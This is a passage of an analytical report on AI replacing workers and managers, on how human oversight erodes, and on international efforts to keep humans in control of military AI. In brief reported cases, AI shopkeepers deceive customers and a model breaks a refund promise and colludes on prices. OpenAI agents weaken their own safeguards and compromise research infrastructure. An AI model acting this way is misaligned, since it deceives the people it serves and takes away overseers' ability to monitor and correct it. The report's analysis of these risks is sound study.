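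A client who tries the AI first and hires a professional only if it fails can expect to save 41.3 percent of the professional's fee, before paying for the AI's attempt. That saving is 261 dollars on a project of average price and 83 dollars on the median one. If each attempt cost 150 dollars, the most that the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5, trying the AI first would save money on the average project but not on the median one.

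The client must also be able to recognise failed work. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, it supplied an attractive one from an image generator, but the 3D model it had built was crude and had no textures. An automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3 percent. A firm that dismissed everyone who knew the work would struggle to tell which results were usable.

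The index leaves out work with clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, whereas employees often have to find out what needs doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. AI can therefore do a large minority of self-contained projects but not yet most whole jobs. That may still reduce employment, because a team of ten whose AI does two fifths of the work might need only six people.

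### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over.

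Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

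Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young people also left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. The decline in employment was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to hand over whole tasks. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Both patterns fit automation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and several other explanations remain possible:

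- **Interest rates.** They began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points. However, the measure of sensitivity reflects mainly industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work.
- **The end of the pandemic boom.** Employment of young people in exposed occupations had surged by mid-2020, relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which 13 merely undo the boom. The other 17 take it below its level of 2018–19.
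- **Education.** Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Among firms tracked only since 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect.
- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the spread of working from home accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data.

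A more basic doubt is whether the sample is representative. ADP's clients are larger than typical firms, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data, but in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it was about 2 points and could easily have been zero. Administrative records from the US government show similar patterns by age and industry, but the national effect could still be much smaller than 19 percent.

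### Studies that find little effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. But the surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much unaided, and the study mainly follows people who already had jobs, so it could largely miss graduates who were never hired.

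In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. A Yale analysis dated 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

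These results are compatible with a large effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them worked in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would have lowered total employment in the sample by only about 1 percent. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent.

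Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not gives a result closer to that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) identified American companies that had advertised for staff to build generative AI into their business. Within six quarters, junior employment at these companies fell by a little under a tenth relative to other firms, mainly because they slowed hiring, while senior employment did not fall. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it.

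Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not changed their firm's employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

### Missing jobs and national statistics

The newest American figures suggest weak hiring more than mass layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

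The report measures the shortfall against a trend line, so the figure includes the effects of everything that changed after 2019, including higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring, both of which the researchers mention. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. That difference fits the payroll study, but it is modest.

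*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The count leaves out jobs that firms never advertised or never refilled. As of June, Goldman used its model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. In August the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but a memo in late October warned that they had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

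National productivity statistics cannot show whether firms are replacing workers with AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. If AI had replaced all 1.5 million of the missing white-collar workers without any loss of output, output per worker would have risen by about 0.9 percent over three and a half years, because the United States has about 159 million payroll jobs. That is roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

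The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share was already falling well before generative AI, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies as well as automation. The decline also doesn't show why firms automate, since a monopolist that replaced staff to save money would lower labour's share just as a firm under pressure from rivals would.

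### What companies say about their cuts

Company announcements are the most vivid evidence that AI is replacing workers, but companies have reasons to make such claims. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said AI agents had helped the company cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so his statement also promoted its products. The company moved some of those support workers to other roles.

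In February 2026 the payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey credited AI tools, and the share price rose sharply. But Block had more than doubled its staff since 2019, so it might have cut many of these jobs anyway. When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, it stressed the need to be leaner in an age of AI. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI and had to do with the company's culture.

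Some companies cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the employees' work. The software company Atlassian said it cut about a tenth of its employees in March 2026 partly to fund AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that the money for people's roles was going to AI even where AI was not replacing them. Worldwide AI-related investment will exceed a trillion dollars in 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

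The reasons companies give for job cuts also change faster than the technology. By Challenger's count, American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of the month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265, although AI had not become any less capable. Companies now most often attribute their 2026 cuts to market and economic conditions. Employers have been more guarded in official filings. New York State added a box about automation to its mass layoff notices in March 2025, and in early 2026 news organisations reported that none of about 160 companies had ticked it.

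A few firms have reversed decisions to replace workers with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs in July 2025, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. But calls were increasing, and the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back. In both cases customers or staff noticed the problem quickly. A company that stops hiring juniors might not notice its mistake for years, until it runs short of experienced people.

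### Whether rivals are the reason

Little evidence isolates the effect of competition. A good test would measure whether firms whose rivals gained access to AI earlier, for an unrelated reason, cut more staff than similar firms whose rivals did not. The payroll studies don't make this comparison. They measure exposure to AI by occupation, so they give an accountant the same exposure at a monopoly as at a firm with fifty competitors.

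IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in early 2025, and 64 percent agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they understand their value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. This fits the overview's picture of firms that hurry because others do, but the question was about investment, not staff, and IBM sells AI services to such executives. Fear of falling behind is also different from losing customers. If managers adopt AI mainly because it is fashionable, firms that ignore it may do well.

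Dorsey described competitive pressure when he announced Block's cuts. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather act early than be forced to later. The low number of cuts attributed to AI in October suggests that his prediction is not coming true, unless companies are shrinking without announcing it or giving other reasons for their cuts.

Differences between industries give only indirect evidence. Falk and Tsoukalas's model predicts the most over-automation where many firms compete. Yet Firooz and colleagues confirm from job advertisements that large firms are more likely to adopt AI. In the latest Census Bureau survey, also reported by Lichtenberg, more than half of American workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use AI within six months, while growth has slowed among those with fewer than 10. Small firms often face fierce competition,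 so competition cannot be the only factor. But they also have less money to spend on new systems, which could hide its effect.

Firms would have reason to automate even without rivals, because a monopolist also keeps the savings when a machine does a job for less. Furman estimated that about 10 people with AI could do much of the Council of Economic Advisers' analysis, according to EconoTimes. The council has no competitor that could put it out of business, so any cuts there would be to save money. Shareholders may also reward companies for cutting jobs, whatever their rivals are doing.

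The clearest evidence that firms adopting a technology harm their rivals comes from robots, an older technology than AI. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, in *Competing with Robots* (2020), studied French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Firms that bought robots became more productive and employed more workers overall. Their competitors lost sales and cut more jobs than the adopters added.

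This supports the overview's claim that non-adopters lose. Many of the French workers who lost their jobs had employers without robots, and those employers would have blamed weak sales. If AI works the same way, layoff counts like today's will miss many of the people who lose their jobs because of it. But the firms that adopted robots may have been better managed to begin with, which would explain part of their success. French factories also had to buy expensive machines that rivals could not quickly match, whereas most firms can subscribe to the same AI models within a day, so AI adopters may have little time to take customers from firms that wait.

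### Out-competed firms and mass unemployment

There is little sign so far that firms without AI are going out of business. In the Census survey, only 25 percent of American workplaces report using it. Firooz and colleagues examined whether industries that hired more AI specialists became more dominated by their largest firm. Between 2010 and 2018, the top firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries with one standard deviation more growth in AI hiring. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI now lets leading firms take over their markets. The sales data cover only companies listed on the stock market, so they provide little evidence about small firms.

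The data are also far from showing mass unemployment, although the job market was weak in late 2026 and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. At Goldman's estimate of 11,000 lost jobs a month, AI would take about 13 years to add one percentage point to American unemployment, even if nobody who lost a job found another. That estimate includes only industries where AI had measurable effects by June, and it covers a period when the best models could do at most about a sixth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. By November, the best models could do two fifths. Employers usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the latest models' effects on hiring may not appear in payroll records until well after 2026.

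## Managers: tests of AI in charge of businesses and research

A firm that has replaced most of its workers still needs someone to decide what to sell, whom to hire and when to drop a failing project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to hand these decisions to AI too, because human managers will be too slow. They add that an AI manager could lay off thousands of people without malice, simply because it was efficient.

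### Shops run by AI

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in early 2025 in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, found suppliers online, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. People from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in long-running jobs, filled the shelves.

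Claudius lost money, and the shop's value fell from about 1,000 dollars to under 800. It passed up an offer of 100 dollars for a pack of soft drinks that cost 15 online. Staff talked it into giving discounts and selling metal cubes at a loss. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and for a while claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For a second phase later that year, Anthropic upgraded the model, added better tools for tracking stock and customers, and introduced an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. But Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic gave much of the credit for the improvement to routine procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Sales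 stayed small, with revenue of 2,649 dollars towards a quarterly target of 15,000, according to a summary of the second phase of *Project Vend*.

The Wall Street Journal tried the same system in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters persuaded the AI to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5, and used a forged board document to strip the AI chief executive of its authority. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

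AI managers do better in simulations, where people don't try to trick them for fun. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model 500 dollars and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about 5,500 dollars, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about 63,000, roughly eight times Claude's result. Developers have released much stronger models since.

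Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, also cheated. It promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and in a version with competing machines it agreed with its rivals to keep prices high. This fits the concern raised in the overview that competition favours systems with fewer scruples, although here the system was told to be ruthless.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco with an AI called Luna as its manager. Luna chose the goods and hired the staff. Andon Labs remained the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's pay, so humans still made the most important decisions about them.

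None of these trials tested whether competition makes firms hand over management to AI. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the shops to learn how the AI would fail, and they would not have lost the business to a rival if a person had set the prices instead.

### Software that manages people

Many ordinary employers already use software for parts of a manager's job. In 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. About 90 percent of the American firms used at least one, compared with 79 percent on average in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. The definition is broad, and much of this software is far simpler than a language model. Still, 28 percent of managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable for the tools' decisions, and 27 percent could not easily follow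 the tools' logic.

Decisions about pay and dismissal are more sensitive. ResumeBuilder, a careers website, surveyed 1,342 American managers in June 2025, and about six in ten said they used AI in decisions about the people who reported to them. Of those, most used it for raises and promotions, and 64 percent used it for dismissals. More than a fifth often let it make the final decision without human input, yet nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed. The survey is weak evidence of the exact shares because it was an online poll by a company seeking publicity. "Using AI" could also mean anything from asking a chatbot to polish a letter to letting it choose whom to dismiss.

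The fact that people can overrule software is also little evidence of how they use that power. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was hardly more than symbolic.

Employers may have good reasons to discourage staff from overruling automated recommendations. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants who overrode a stocking tool reduced profitability by almost 6 percent on average, though their changes helped with products whose sales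 were still growing. Both findings support the claim that the automation of decisions follows the automation of tasks, but neither depends on competition, since a monopolist would also want workers who stay and shelves stocked with the right parts.

### AI research

AI companies are the best-documented case of competitors delegating work to AI, because they sell to the same customers, watch each other closely and publish figures on how they use their own models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human help.

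| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The models improved less than the table suggests if researchers have learned to hand over only what agents do well, and more if they now hand over harder work.

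Spending has risen even faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher was using over 600 dollars of AI a day by mid-August, at list prices. By October the figure was 2,400 dollars. In August agents were already working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, so a researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing agents would have had about 39 minutes for each day of their work.

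People still make the main decisions. According to OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and a person had to steer them at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. So far, researchers at OpenAI have mostly become managers of agents, and the same is starting to happen elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10 percent of users of OpenAI's Codex tool manage three or more agents at once at least once a week.

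This division of labour may not last, because it makes human judgement the slow part. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and agents make that half eight times as fast. A project then takes 56 percent as long as before, and human work fills 89 percent of that time. Even instant coding would only halve the project's original length. A lab that wants to go much faster has to speed up the planning and judging too, and one way is to delegate them to AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

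METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when models from other labs were included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.

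Forecasters disagree about where this leads. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors, may be less than a year away by a naive extrapolation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year. But much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing which research to pursue. Extrapolating from those tasks to that choice assumes that AI will learn to set goals as quickly as it learned to write code.

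Competition puts pressure on AI companies to continue. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules in the same week that the company described how AI was accelerating its work. Competition also limits outside scrutiny. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Independent checks matter because a company may underestimate its own progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

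Rivalry is not the only motive, however, because OpenAI also wants automated researchers to work on safety.

### Why checking shrinks

Human oversight can fade without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose checking one of an AI's decisions costs 10 dollars in employee time and catches 80 percent of errors, and each uncaught error costs the firm 2,000 dollars. Checking saves the firm money only while the AI errs more than once in 160 decisions.

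| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Loss that one check prevents | Does the firm check? | Uncaught errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $160 | Yes | 20 |
| 10 | $16 | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | $11.20 | Yes | 1.4 |
| 6 | $9.60 | No | 6 |
| 1 | $1.60 | No | 1 |

When the AI improves from seven errors to six, the firm stops checking and the number of uncaught errors more than quadruples. The firm still saves money overall, so by its own accounts it was right to stop. But if each error also does $18,000 of harm to outsiders, checks are worth making until errors are rarer than one in 1,600. A firm that counts only its own losses will stop checking long before that.

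A monopolist would stop checking at the same point. Competition matters if checking causes delays that lose customers. If the delay costs another 30 dollars per decision in lost business, the firm stops checking when errors fall below one in 40 decisions.

A firm could check one in every hundred of an AI's decisions, rather than all or none, at an average cost of 10 cents per decision. In 100,000 decisions with one error per thousand, this sample would turn up about one error. If the AI's error rate rose tenfold, it would turn up about eight. Sampling would therefore reveal a decline in the AI's performance, but it would probably miss a single disastrous decision.

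Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) argue that better systems also make each check less rewarding for the person who does it. If an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, so is a reviewer who approves everything without looking, and the employer can hardly tell that reviewer from a careful one. A bonus for each error caught would have to grow as errors became rarer. Even people who try hard miss rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by showing baggage screeners fake images of weapons, so that they regularly have something to find.

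Firms might use AI to check AI because it is much cheaper, but agents can weaken those checks. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

### What keeps people in charge

The law slows the transfer of top-level decisions to AI. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. Companies also remain liable for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep checking an AI's work. If the firm in the example had to pay the full 20,000 dollars for each error, it would keep checking until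 errors fell below one in 1,600. But requiring a human signature does not ensure careful review, and a board can approve an AI's plan as quickly as Uber's reviewers approved its closures.

Much of what managers know is also hard to hand over to AI because nobody has written it down. A sales director may know which client always threatens to leave but never does. Claudius had instructions and a web browser but often couldn't tell when its customers were joking. Managers' advantage shrinks as firms record more meetings and messages and give AI access to them, although people may share less useful information once they know AI has access to what they say.

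Unlike the weavers in the overview's loom comparison, managers have a say in what gets automated, and people whose income is at risk can block a profitable technology. David Atkin and colleagues (2017) gave football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new tool that wasted less material. Few adopted it, largely because it slowed down the cutters, who were paid by the piece and so told the owners that it did not work. Adoption rose when the researchers offered workers a bonus of about a month's wages for demonstrating the tool honestly. Managers have far more influence than cutters, so they could probably resist for longer. Strong competition would weaken this resistance, since owners who are losing money have more reason to overrule their managers. This could be the most important way rivalry affects the claim that management will be automated after labour, but nobody has yet measured the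 effect.

### Whether firms can take decisions back

The overview's last claim is that people lose the skills they would need to resume control. Some skill loss does happen, and it can be quick. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent a few months afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, and a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of the fall.

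People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with half randomly assigned to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the rest. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than an observational study, but the experiment covered only one short session.

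The thinking skills that managers need may fade more easily than manual skills when software takes over. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next, especially those whose minds tended to wander while the automation flew. If the same holds for business, a manager who has let software plan for years might still know how to run a meeting but struggle to judge a plan.

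People can relearn lost skills as long as someone can still teach them. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because of worries about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. Recovery is harder when an occupation stops recruiting beginners, because its last experts eventually retire.

Firms have also taken decisions back from AI, as Klarna did when it returned to human customer service agents. In a larger reversal in 2021, the American property company Zillow closed a business that bought houses at prices an algorithm helped to set. It wrote off about 300 million dollars in one quarter and cut about 25% of its staff. According to press reports, managers trying to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, had limited their pricing experts' power to question the algorithm. The case supports the overview's account of why people give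 up control, but not its claim that they cannot regain it. Zillow could stop buying houses because it still had a profitable advertising business, and ordinary buyers and estate agents still knew how to price a home.

A system is much harder to abandon when everyday operations depend on it. The British Post Office used faulty accounting software called Horizon to prosecute hundreds of innocent branch managers for theft and fraud. A judge found in 2019 that earlier versions of Horizon had not been reliable, yet the Post Office was still running it in 2025 because no replacement was ready. People still knew how to keep accounts, but thousands of branches shared the system, and switching it off would have closed them.

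AI labs fall somewhere between these cases. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy. A leading company in a race could therefore still switch systems off and accept the delay. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model further in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving to other models. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically sacrifice to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount.

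## Attempts to slow the races and keep people in control

Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter on the AI race with six suggestions. The table matches each suggestion with the claims it would address.

| Suggestion | What it would change | Claims it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Firms could not win customers by skipping safety work | Non-adopters lose (in part) |
| Data documentation | Companies would report and justify the data they train on | None directly |
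| Human oversight | People would make the key decisions, above all on nuclear launch | Speed forces delegation; people cannot step in; management follows labour |
| AI for cyberdefence | Fewer cyberattacks would succeed | Automatic retaliation spreads errors |
| International coordination | States could hold back with less fear of being undercut | Speed forces delegation; automatic retaliation spreads errors |
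| Public control of general-purpose AI | Nations could build advanced AI together, as they study particle physics at CERN | Speed forces delegation; non-adopters lose |

None of these suggestions deals with job losses, which Falk and Tsoukalas's automation tax would reduce, and none directly stops people from losing the skills they would need to take back control. Human oversight is also not enough on its own if waiting for a person loses battles or customers, because something has to make every competitor accept the delay. Governments and companies have tried to do this with promises, treaties and laws.

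### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never said this together before.

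The promise required little of either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also covers only the final decision, so a president who orders a launch within minutes because of a software warning of an attack would still be keeping it. Its main value is that officials in either country can now cite it against anyone who proposes an automatic system.

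Donald Trump and Xi went further, at least in words. They agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to all weapons.

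Bessent's fuller comments were narrower. He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted by Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. The word "major" matters because a flash war would start with minor actions. If machines may respond in kind to a drone or a hacked server, the exchange could become major before anybody has to be consulted. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

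### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them.

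*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, most states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer described it as binding. Russia reportedly objected to those words as well. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

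A group of government experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft a text on autonomous weapons, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Her assessment is hard to square with the wording, since Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028.

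Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere, as others did to ban land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty doesn't need Russian or American consent, but it binds only the countries that join, and the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban.

Voluntary declarations have also had limited support. Reuters reported in February 2026 that only 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain had signed its declaration, and that the United States and China had not. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

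### What humanitarian lawyers propose

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published the most detailed proposal for what a treaty should say. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
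- limits on all the others, covering the types of target, how long, how widely and at what scale they operate, and whether civilians are present;
- human supervision, with time to intervene and a way to switch the weapon off.

These rules are mainly meant to protect civilians, but some would also make a flash war less likely. A weapon that shuts down after an hour, or cannot leave a small area, can take part in only a limited number of rounds of retaliation. If the investigators of the Zaporizhzhia attack are right, the Russian drone broke several of the proposed rules, because it searched for a target where civilians were present and had no antenna through which anyone could have stopped it.

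Much of the AI used in recent wars would fall outside the proposal. The ICRC does not count a drone as autonomous if it only locks onto a target that a pilot has chosen, which excludes most self-guided drones in Ukraine. Its paper also leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven. A treaty like this would therefore not have affected the strike on the Minab school.

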